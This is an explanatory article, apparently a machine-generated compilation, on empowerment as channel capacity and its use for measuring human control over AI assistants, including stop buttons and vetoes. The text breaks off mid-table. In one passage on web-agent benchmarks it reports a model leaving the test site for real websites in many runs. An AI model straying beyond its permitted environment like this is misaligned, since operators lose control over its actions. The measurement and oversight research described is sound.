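# Empowerment: measuring human control as channel capacity from actions to future world states

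## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures how much an agent can change what happens next. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a person. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its actions can carry into the future state of its world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*, as something an artificial agent could pursue when it had no more specific goal. Researchers have since applied it to people, particularly those working with an AI system whose behaviour partly determines what their actions achieve.

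Klyubin and colleagues saw two problems with measuring somebody's influence by simply counting the actions open to them. Different actions can have the same result, as when a hundred buttons all ring the same bell. A single action can also have different results on different occasions, as when a button works only some of the time. Channel capacity accounts for both problems by discounting duplicate and unreliable actions. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

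### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value before anyone looks:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Suppose one person puts a coin in a box, choosing which side faces up, and sends the box to a second person, who opens it. Jolts along the way turn the coin over one time in ten. The side the first person chose is the input, $X$, and the side the second person finds is the output, $Y$. A channel is the rule $p(y \mid x)$ that gives the probability of each output for each input. In this channel, either side arrives unchanged with probability 0.9 and flipped with probability 0.1.

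Mutual information is the number of bits that the output reveals, on average, about the input:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the input. For the jolted box, it is always 0.47 bits. If the first person chooses heads and tails equally often, the output has 1 bit of entropy and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the first person chooses heads nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. If the first person always chooses heads, it is zero, because the choice never varies and the second person has nothing to learn about it.

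The box is the same in all three cases and only the sender's habits differ. Channel capacity takes the habits out by assuming the best ones:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The best strategy with this box is to choose both sides equally often, which gives it a capacity of 0.53 bits. A box that never jolted would have a capacity of 1 bit, and one that turned the coin over half the time would have a capacity of zero. A box that *always* turned the coin over would also have a capacity of 1 bit, since the second person could read the coin backwards. Capacity measures how reliably the output depends on the input, not whether the sender got the side they wanted.

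### The definition, and a grid to try it on

Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as sending a message. The agent's actions are the input, a later state is the output, and the world in between is the channel. Write $A_t^n = (A_t, A_{t+1}, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$ for a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ for the state once the last of them has taken effect. The number $n$ is the horizon. Then $n$-step empowerment is

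$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n}) = \max_{p(a^n)} \sum_{a^n,\,s} p(a^n)\, p(s \mid a^n) \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a^n)}{\sum_{b^n} p(b^n)\, p(s \mid b^n)}$$

The fraction compares the probability of a state after one sequence with its probability averaged over all the sequences being considered. If every sequence leads to the same distribution over states, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the empowerment are both 0.

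This formula uses only the final state, so differences along the way count only if they affect that state. It is also "open-loop", meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and cannot adjust the third action after seeing the results of the first two. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) still starts from the 2005 definition, rewritten for a given current state, and traces the later versions that allow for feedback.

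Empowerment is simple to calculate in a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state, which is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in their survey, *Empowerment*.

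The standard example is an endless square grid. An agent can stay put or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and the state is its position. In one step, the five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In two steps, there are 25 action sequences, but they lead to only 13 cells because many end in the same place. North-then-east leads to the same cell as east-then-north, and five sequences end at the starting cell. Two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. It would be 4.64 bits if every sequence led to a different cell. In general, the agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. In five steps, 3,125 sequences lead to 61 cells, so empowerment is 5.93 bits.

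If the agent stays where it is whichever move it tries, its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment is also 0 if a wind carries it to a random cell, because its position changes but its actions don't affect where it lands. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that death also reduces empowerment to 0, since all of an agent's actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten it.

Empowerment takes intermediate values when moves are unreliable. Suppose each of the five actions leads to its intended cell nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the other four at random. The agent still has five actions and five reachable cells, but its one-step empowerment drops from 2.32 bits to 1.65, about what an agent with three perfectly reliable options would have. Neither the number of actions nor the number of reachable states therefore measures empowerment when outcomes are noisy.

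Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of states that the measurement distinguishes. In one of the 2005 experiments, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to select the actions of an agent whose sensor had sixteen states. When the agent could jump far enough, four well-chosen actions were enough to reach the 4-bit maximum for sixteen states, so adding more actions could not have increased its empowerment.

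### A property of the situation

In the two-step grid, someone who always walks north twice produces no mutual information between their actions and their final cell. Someone who picks each move at random produces 3.54 bits, slightly less than the maximum because random moves lead back to the start too often. The capacity is 3.70 bits for both, because it depends only on $p(s \mid a^n)$, the probability that each action sequence would lead to each final state, and not on the walker's habits.

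Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, explain empowerment by imagining the agent's controller removed, which leaves an "empty shell", the body and what it could do. The distribution over actions that achieves the channel capacity is therefore not a forecast of what the agent will do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call it a device for scoring a state. A person who wants something does not spread their actions evenly over every reachable outcome, and the definition does not require them to.

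The 2005 papers also call capacity causal, in contrast to mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric ($I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$), so it cannot distinguish a cause from its effect. Capacity has a direction, since maximising over $p(x)$ only makes sense if somebody can set $X$ at will.

That argument also requires, as Salge and colleagues explain, that the channel describe what happens when the agent *sets* the action, which can differ from what an observer sees happening alongside it. Suppose somebody carries an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains, and it rains on half of all days. A record of those days looks like a perfect channel from umbrella to rain, and the capacity formula returns 1 bit. If the person tossed a coin to decide whether to carry the umbrella, the connection would vanish, because their real influence over the rain is 0 bits. Maximising over actions does not correct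 this error, so empowerment is causal only if the channel is already causal.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, prefer mutual information, which they describe as the factual influence of one variable on another, to capacity, which they describe as the potential influence. Capacity gives weight to inputs that rarely or never occur, and the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, argue that how specifically a cause controls its effect has no well-defined value without a probability distribution over the cause. Capacity uses the distribution that maximises mutual information, which is a substantive choice.

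Empowerment measures what a person could do rather than what they actually do, which seems defensible for a measure of control. A prisoner and a guest who never try the door behave identically, and they differ only in what would happen if they tried it. The drawback is that an option counts in full even if the person doesn't know about it or would never consider taking it.

### Why its authors wanted it

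Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, that would work for any organism or robot without redesign for each task. They were not thinking about human oversight of machines. They started from a puzzle about evolution. A single wrong action can kill an animal, populations are finite and often small, and death alone gives little feedback about what to do. Some local signal of being in a good position would help.

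The researchers who introduced empowerment noticed that many specific signals indicate how many options an agent has. Sugar around a bacterium means it can survive longer and so reach more places. High rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things they could do. Players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they discovered that, other things being equal, it is better to have more "mobility", the number of moves available to a player. Empowerment was meant to generalise mobility, without counting duplicate actions or differences due to noise. The researchers summarised the principle of maximising it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

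The early evidence came from toy worlds. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid. A box that would not move blocked some paths, and five-step empowerment near it fell from 5.93 bits to as low as 5.86. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now choose among combinations of its own position and the box's. The formula has no term for boxes, so these differences came entirely from the box's effect on the channel. In a ten-by-ten maze, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and tended to be highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to all the others. These results are sensible, but they show only that the measure identifies well-connected places in worlds small enough to enumerate. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the work so far was not conclusive on the larger claim that evolved creatures behave as if they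 were maximising empowerment.

The $S$ in the 2005 formula stands for the agent's own *sensor*, so empowerment counts only control whose effects the agent can perceive. The paper draws on the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive the world in terms of what they can do in it. In its example, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know that you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. Similarly, when the agent in the box example could push the box but sensed only its own position, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere.

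Work on human control mostly measures the capacity from a person's actions to the future state of the world, rather than to what the person will observe. The two measures are the same if the person can observe everything in the modelled state. Otherwise the difference can matter, because a person may have large effects that they never learn about. Anyone applying the measure has to decide which variables to include and how to estimate the capacity when nobody can list all the outcomes.

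### A human, an assistant and a world

The case that matters from here on has two agents in it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set it up as follows. At each step the world is in a state $s$. A human chooses an action $a_h$ and an assistant, the AI system, chooses an action $a_r$ at the same moment. The next state $s'$ then follows with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$. The assistant acts by a policy $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$, a rule giving the probability of each of its actions in each state. From the human's side, the assistant is part of what lies between action and outcome, so the human's channel averages over whatever the assistant might do:

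$$p_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

The human's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from their actions to future world states. The assistant's policy affects this channel, so the same person, with the same abilities in the same room, can have more or less empowerment depending on how the assistant behaves.

The human from the grid is now in a room with four doors, and the assistant controls the locks. The human can stay or try a door, and the state is the human's position one step later.

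| What the assistant does | The human's one-step empowerment |
|---|---|
| Leaves all four doors unlocked | $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits |
| Locks two of them | $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits |
| Tosses a hidden coin and locks all or none | 1 bit |
| Locks all four | 0 bits |
| Carries the human to a room of its own choosing | 0 bits |

The third row shows that unpredictability itself lowers empowerment. If the human could see the locks before acting, empowerment would be 2.32 bits half the time and 0 the other half, or 1.16 on average. Hiding the coin lowers it to 1. In the last row, the human may be delighted with the room, but nothing they did affected which one it was. *AvE* (2020), an early proposal for assistants of this kind, draws a similar contrast between clearing a path for the human and carrying them to the goal, and describes an agent that does the former.

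The assistant cannot raise the human's empowerment above 2.32 bits, because the human has only five actions and a choice among five carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. The assistant can bring empowerment closer to that limit by making the actions more reliable or giving them more distinct effects.

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the human's actions and future states over all the ways the human could behave, with the assistant's policy held fixed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximisation and measures the mutual information under the way both parties actually behave, which it calls effective empowerment. For example, a human who never leaves the chair, in a room whose doors the assistant always keeps unlocked, has 2.32 bits of empowerment but zero effective empowerment. If the assistant then locks every door, empowerment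 falls to zero and effective empowerment stays at zero.

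## Choosing the variables and computing the capacity

The room with four unlocked doors gave the human 2.32 bits because the state recorded where they were one step later. If it had recorded only whether they had left the room, the figure would have been 1 bit, the logarithm of two outcomes. Any empowerment figure depends on how the analyst decides which variables make up the outcome, whether to read them at the end or along the way, how far ahead to look, how finely to divide the possibilities, and whether to let the person react to events as they unfold.

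### What counts as a different outcome

Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions are equivalent if the outcome is only which page lies open afterwards, but if it includes what the reader felt and saw while turning the page, they differ and the choice of hand can carry 1 bit. In the 2005 papers, the outcome is whatever the agent's own sensors register. A measure of control over the world has no such default, so whoever defines it has to choose which variables matter. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, represent this choice as a matrix that selects the parts of the future state to count.

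The endless grid shows how much the description matters. An agent makes two moves, each to a neighbouring cell or to nowhere, and only the record of the result varies:

| What the analyst records | Empowerment over two moves |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent ended where it began | 1 bit |
| Its final east–west position | $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits |
| Its final cell | $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits |
| The cell after each move | $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits |

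Splitting outcomes into finer ones can never lower the capacity. The last row reaches the maximum for 25 action sequences because it separates sequences such as north-then-east and east-then-north, which pass through different cells but finish in the same one. The 2005 definition already allowed a sequence of readings in place of the final one. But with a record this complete, empowerment may no longer distinguish good positions from bad. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would count as a separate outcome, and empowerment would be the same everywhere.

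A long horizon can have the same effect. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. A horizon that is too short leaves out whatever the agent needs more steps to reach. With one step, an agent in a closet whose walls are a step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field, and a pushable box six steps away adds nothing to five-step empowerment.

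Many recent papers replace the fixed horizon with a random one. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) samples the state $t$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the timescale. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the average look-ahead is nine steps, and nearer states count for more than distant ones. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but researchers still have to choose $\gamma$.

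Positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so a computer that counts states must first sort them into bins. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a line that can move 0.2 either way, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none. The difference comes entirely from the rounding. Very fine bins also distort the estimate when data are limited. If each bin holds only one or two observations, every action seems to have its own distinct result, and the estimate rises to the logarithm of the number of actions regardless of the true value.

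What the person knows before acting also affects the result. In the room where a hidden coin decided the locks, seeing the locks first was worth 1.16 bits on average and not seeing them 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule, in which $R$ is the full situation and $K$ is a partial description of it:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

Average empowerment never falls when the person learns more about their situation before choosing.

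### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Once the analyst has fixed the variables and knows the channel $p(s \mid a)$, the remaining task is to find the distribution over actions that maximises mutual information. In a noisy world no simple count gives the answer. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published the standard method in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action some starting probability $p(a)$, for instance the same for all.
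2. Work out the average outcome distribution, $q(s) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(s \mid a)$.
3. For each action, compute how far its own outcomes lie from that average:
$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s \mid a)}{q(s)}$$
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, stops growing.

The quantity $d(a)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how much one distribution differs from another. Each update shifts probability from actions with ordinary results to actions with distinctive ones. Every action must start with a positive probability, because multiplication can't raise a probability of zero.

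Suppose a person can tell a machine to stop. The command works nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, and the machine never stops without the command. The person's two inputs are giving the command and staying silent, and the two outcomes are "stopped" and "running".

| Round | Probability of giving the command | $d$(command) | $d$(silence) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 0.654 | 0.862 | 0.758 |
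| 1 | 46.4% | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| 2 | 45.8% | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| Limit | 45.6% | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

At the start, silence is the more distinctive input because its result is certain, so its probability rises. The process settles with the command at 45.6% and silence at 54.4%. For this simple channel there is also an exact formula:

$$C = \log_2\!\left(1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.1^{1/9}\right) = \log_2 1.697 = 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

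Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of states an agent can bring about. By this measure, the person has 1.7 options instead of 2. The jolted box in the coin example also failed one time in ten, but its capacity was only 0.53 bits because it could corrupt either message. Here only the stop command can fail, so there is doubt about whether somebody gave it only when the machine is still running.

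The bottom row of the table illustrates a condition that holds for every channel. At the optimum, every input in use is equally far, in KL divergence, from the average output, and that distance is the capacity. An input closer than this gets no probability. Suppose the machine had a third button that stopped it half the time. Its outcome distribution would be only 0.02 bits from the average, so adding the button would leave the capacity at 0.76 bits. The condition also provides a stopping rule. The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest $d(a)$, so a programmer can stop once the gap between them is small enough. At the start of the example, these bounds are 0.758 and 0.862 bits.

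Geometrically, capacity is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every action's outcome distribution, with distance measured by KL divergence. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that follow whole strategies. A state has high empowerment when the distributions over future states that the agent can produce from it are spread widely around a centre.

### Reacting to events

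The algorithm treats each action sequence as a single input, which suits an agent that carries out a fixed plan blindly, but people watch what happens and adjust. Suppose the stop button is a toggle that switches the machine between running and stopped nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing, and a person has two chances to press it. If they must decide on both presses beforehand, they do best to press once or not at all, since a second press would usually restart the machine. Their capacity is still 0.76 bits. If they can look between presses, they will press again only if the first press failed, and so can stop the machine 99 times in 100. The capacity rises to 0.96 bits when each strategy counts as an input.

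Feedback complicates the measurement, because the person's actions now depend on the world as well as the other way round. Imagine somebody who watches a light that comes on at random and presses a button to match whatever it last did. Over ten rounds, their presses and the light share 9 bits of mutual information, and their control over the light is zero. James Massey's directed information, introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. For actions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ and states $S_1, \ldots, S_n$, where each action comes just before the state with the same number,

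$$I(A_{1:n} \to S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{1:t-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the newest state, beyond what the earlier states already give. For the light-watcher every term is zero, because the earlier states determine every press. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) states the accompanying conservation law, that the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences equals the directed information from actions to states plus the directed information from states back to actions. Since the first of these is zero for the light-watcher, all 9 bits are directed information from the light to the person.

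Philippe Capdepuy brought directed information into the definition of empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply it to a human working beside an assistant. They argue that the human sees the state while acting, so the measure should allow for it. Over a window of $T$ steps starting in state $s$, with the assistant's policy $\pi_r$ held fixed,

$$\mathfrak{E}_h(s \mid \pi_r) = \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{h,1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}) \;\le\; T\log_2|\mathcal{A}_h|$$

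The maximum is over all strategies that choose each action based on what has happened so far, and $|\mathcal{A}_h|$ is the number of actions available to the human at each step. The result is in bits for the whole window, so doubling the window can double it. It is never smaller than the 2005 quantity, because the strategies include plans fixed in advance and the trajectory includes the final state. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the most generous way of counting the influence a situation allows.

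Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (2025), Tiomkin, Salge and Polani constructed a scenario where it does make a difference. An agent stands to the left of a narrow bridge over deadly water, with a large open area on the far side, and wind pushes it in a random direction on three moves in ten. When empowerment is calculated for plans fixed in advance, it falls towards the middle of the bridge because many crossings would end in the water, so an agent that moves towards higher empowerment never crosses. When it is calculated for an agent that can correct its course, it rises steadily across the bridge. The two measures agree when there is no wind and differ more as the wind gets stronger.

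Tiomkin and colleagues, however, maximise the mutual information between the final state and everything before it, including the states the agent observed on the way, rather than the directed information. They acknowledge that this includes the influence of those states and of random noise, but use it because a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it. The difference matters for a measure of control. If a coin lands at the first step and then stays put, their formula gives 1 bit for an onlooker who cannot touch it, while the directed information from the onlooker's actions is zero.

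### Continuous worlds and the role of noise

If an agent can choose any real number as its action and an observer can read the effect exactly, the channel has infinite capacity, because one real number can encode any amount of information. Noise keeps the capacity finite. Simulated physics often has no noise, so Jung and colleagues add a little, which one can interpret as the limited precision of real motors and sensors.

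In the simplest case the outcome is the action multiplied by a gain $g$, plus bell-curve (Gaussian) noise of variance $N$. The actions also need a limit, because large enough actions would overcome any noise. The usual limit is a "power" budget $P$ on their average squared size. The capacity is then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g^2 P}{N}\right)$$

If $g^2P/N$ is 15, the capacity is 2 bits. Halving the typical size of the noise quarters $N$ and raises the capacity to 2.97 bits, and each further halving adds about one more bit, without limit. An empowerment figure for a continuous system therefore means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

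Real systems have many actions and many outcomes. Shah and colleagues approximate them by assuming that small actions have proportional effects:

$$\mathfrak{E} \approx \max_{\Sigma_u}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\!\left(CF\,\Sigma_u F^\top C^\top + \Sigma_z\right)}{\det \Sigma_z}, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_u) \le P$$

Here $F$ gives the change in each part of the future state per unit of each action, $C$ picks out the parts that count, $\Sigma_u$ describes how the actions vary and $\Sigma_z$ describes the sensor noise. After a change of coordinates that gives the noise a variance of 1 in every direction, the problem splits into separate dials with gains $\sigma_i$, and the only question left is how to divide the budget among them:

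$$\mathfrak{E} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right), \qquad P_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \mu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Engineers call the solution water-filling. The budget $P$ is like water poured into a tank whose floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ under each dial. The water collects first over the dial with the highest gain and covers others as its level $\mu$ rises. With two dials whose squared gains are 4 and 1, a budget below 0.75 all goes to the stronger one. A budget of 3 splits into 1.875 and 1.125 and gives a capacity of 2.09 bits.

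The budget can change which situation has the higher empowerment. At a budget of 0.5, one dial of squared gain 4 gives 0.79 bits, while two dials of squared gain 2 each give 0.58 bits in total. At a budget of 10, the pair gives 3.46 bits and the single dial gives 2.68. Salge and colleagues found this reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor. A weak motor driven to maximise empowerment swings the pendulum up and balances it, while a strong enough motor leaves it hanging, because it can move the pendulum wherever needed from there. They add that the squared-size budget is mainly a mathematical convenience, and that a fixed range for each motor would often be more realistic.

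When effects are not proportional, Jung and colleagues sample outcomes from a model of the world and run the Blahut–Arimoto steps on the samples. The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. Five possible actions over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences. A poor model also distorts the result. Salge and colleagues note that the calculation does not distinguish uncertainty about what an action does from real randomness, so an option that nobody has studied can appear to give little control.

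### Estimating from behaviour

No one can list every action and outcome of a person editing a document or a program browsing the web. In such settings, researchers usually measure effective empowerment instead of capacity. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and outcomes under the agent's actual behaviour, so measuring it requires only recordings of that behaviour, not a search for the best distribution over actions. According to Ji and colleagues, nobody had yet maximised the capacity itself in large continuous environments, though many learning methods already maximise effective empowerment or something close to it.

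Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply this to AI agents that act through text. In their definition the input is a single action $a$ taken in situation $s$, and the output is a state $s_*$ at a random later time:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_* \mid s)}\right]$$

The ratio compares how likely the later state was given the action with how likely it was given the situation alone. Nobody knows either probability for web pages, so their program, EELMA, learns the ratio by a contrastive method called InfoNCE. It takes a batch of recorded moments, each with a situation, an action and something that the agent observed later. It then trains a neural network to match each moment with its own later observation among all those in the batch, by giving the true pair a high score. One score uses the situation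 and the action, and the other uses the situation alone. After enough training they approximate

$$\log\frac{P(s_* \mid s, a)}{P(s_*)} + c_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\frac{P(s_* \mid s)}{P(s_*)} + c_2$$

Subtracting the second score from the first cancels $P(s_*)$ and leaves the log-ratio in the definition, plus $c_1 - c_2$. The estimate is the average of this difference over the recordings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* had already used the same pair of scores to train an assistant.

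The leftover terms $c_1$ and $c_2$ vanish only with perfect training and unlimited batches, so real estimates are biased in an unknown direction. Some are negative, although true mutual information cannot be. To see how much this matters, Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a small grid with boxes and of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute effective empowerment directly by counting transitions. The rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when they put all cases in the same order, was between 0.80 and 0.94. When another language model reworded the descriptions, so that the same position was phrased in many ways, the typical error in the grid was 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA. These tests support using EELMA to rank states and agents more than they support its specific values in bits.

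Song and colleagues then ran four language models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing AI agents. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher empowerment estimates also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no relationship. Over all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were, did worse. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored high on the imitation Reddit but did its tasks badly, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for real websites. In a customer-service test with airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and did better. With retail tasks, where every model nearly always failed, the smallest models scored highest. They invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

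The estimates were more informative about single events. In one experiment, the agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page. EELMA's estimates averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones, although it had no input marking logging in as important. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an AI agent gains more access than its operators intended.

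For measuring what a *person* could do, the main limitation is that unused options count for nothing, as with the human who never left the chair. Rarely used options count for little. For example, an operator who gives the stop command one time in a hundred has 0.07 bits of effective empowerment, against a capacity of 0.76. If nobody presses the stop button, a factory where it works and a factory where it is disconnected produce identical records, and no amount of such data would let an estimator tell them apart. Records of rare use are also weak evidence that a button is reliable, because one that fails one time in ten still has about a 35% chance of working on all of its first ten presses.

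Song and colleagues could also compute the capacity in the text games, and the agents' effective empowerment fell further below it as the puzzles grew harder. Without that calculation, a low estimate could mean either that the agent had few options or that it had many and used them poorly. Ji and colleagues describe a learned set of strategies as a probe of the capacity. If the strategies lead to clearly different futures, the capacity must be at least large enough to account for those differences. If they don't, the capacity may still be large, because the strategies may have missed some options. Finding out whether an unused option works requires trying it or knowing how the system is built.

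## Bits in a veto and bits in detailed steering

A person can control a plan through approval, which is on–off control over whether it goes ahead, or through steering, which is control over which of many versions of it comes about. For example, diplomats steer a treaty when they negotiate its clauses, while a parliament that can only ratify or reject the treaty controls it through approval.

Empowerment does not reliably distinguish a veto from detailed steering. When actions have reliable results, it depends only on how many outcomes a person can select. A single yes or no has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit, while a free choice among $k$ distinct outcomes carries $\log_2 k$ bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 outcomes. But a person who can only say yes or no can also select among many outcomes by choosing when to answer or by answering more than once.

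### Many bits from yes and no

Suppose a machine digs a tunnel for $T$ steps, and a person can press a stop button before any one of them, or never. If the state records only whether the machine was still running at the end, the button gives 1 bit. If the state records the tunnel's length, each stopping time produces a different outcome, so there are $T+1$ possible outcomes and the button gives $\log_2(T+1)$ bits. With one chance to stop each minute over an eight-hour shift, that is 8.9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general formula, $\log_2(NT+1)$, for a person who can bring about one of $N$ outcomes at any one of $T$ steps, or none at all. The stop button is the case $N=1$.

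Someone who approves or rejects $T$ unrelated plans can produce $2^T$ combinations, which gives $T$ bits. This is an upper limit because it requires every combination to be possible. If the plans are successive stages of one project and a single rejection ends it, only $T+1$ outcomes remain. Ten decisions then give about 3.5 bits instead of 10.

A person can also choose by rejecting options. Suppose an assistant offers $k$ proposals one after another, and the person rejects them until one is acceptable. If they reject all of them, they get whatever happens when no proposal goes ahead. There are $k+1$ possible outcomes, so the person has $\log_2(k+1)$ bits. They would have the same number if the assistant showed them the whole list at once and let them pick one proposal or none. In both cases, whoever writes the list limits which outcomes the person can choose.

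All four people in this table have the same empowerment:

| What the person can do | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject each of three unrelated plans | 8 | 3 bits |
| Stop a machine before any of seven steps, or never | 8 | 3 bits |
| Go through seven proposals and accept one or none | 8 | 3 bits |
| Choose among eight versions of a plan that will go ahead regardless | 8 | 3 bits |

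The person in the last row cannot stop the plan. A total in bits therefore does not show whether someone can approve a plan, steer it, or do both.

How much steering a yes or no provides depends on the question. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the example of Twenty Questions, in which one player tries to identify what the other is thinking of by asking yes/no questions. If each question halves the remaining possibilities, twenty answers single out one thing in about a million, which is 20 bits. Twenty answers to proposals offered one at a time select among only 21 outcomes, one of the proposals or none, which is 4.4 bits.

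Most answers to single proposals carry less than one bit because they are predictable. With seven proposals and all eight endings equally likely, the first answer is "no" seven times in eight and carries 0.54 bits. The person needs an average of 4.4 answers to convey 3 bits. Three answers would be enough if the assistant first asked whether the person wanted one of the first four proposals, then kept halving the remaining options.

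### Splitting the total into two parts

If the total doesn't separate approval from steering, one can still try to divide it. The split below is a derivation made for this purpose, not a result from the empowerment papers, and it needs only the chain rule of mutual information. Let $A$ be the person's action, $S$ the resulting state, and $Y$ a yes/no variable for whether the plan went ahead. Anyone who knows $S$ can read $Y$ from it, so adding $Y$ to $S$ adds no information:

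$$I(A;S) = I(A;S,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;S \mid Y)$$

The on–off part, $I(A;Y)$, is the information the person's action carries about whether the plan happened. The steering part, $I(A;S\mid Y)$, is the information the action carries about everything else once we know whether the plan happened. The identity also holds when commands sometimes fail, as with the stop command that worked nine times in ten.

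Suppose the person can reject a plan or choose one of $k$ versions of it, and every choice works. If they reject with probability $r$ and otherwise use the versions equally often, then

$$I(A;S) = h(r) + (1-r)\log_2 k$$

where $h(r)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. The results for seven versions, and then for a single version, are:

| Versions | How the person behaves | On–off part | Steering part | Total |
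|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Uses rejection and each version equally often | 0.54 | 2.46 | 3.00 |
| 7 | Rejects half the time | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 7 | Never rejects | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 7 | Rejects 99 times in 100 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
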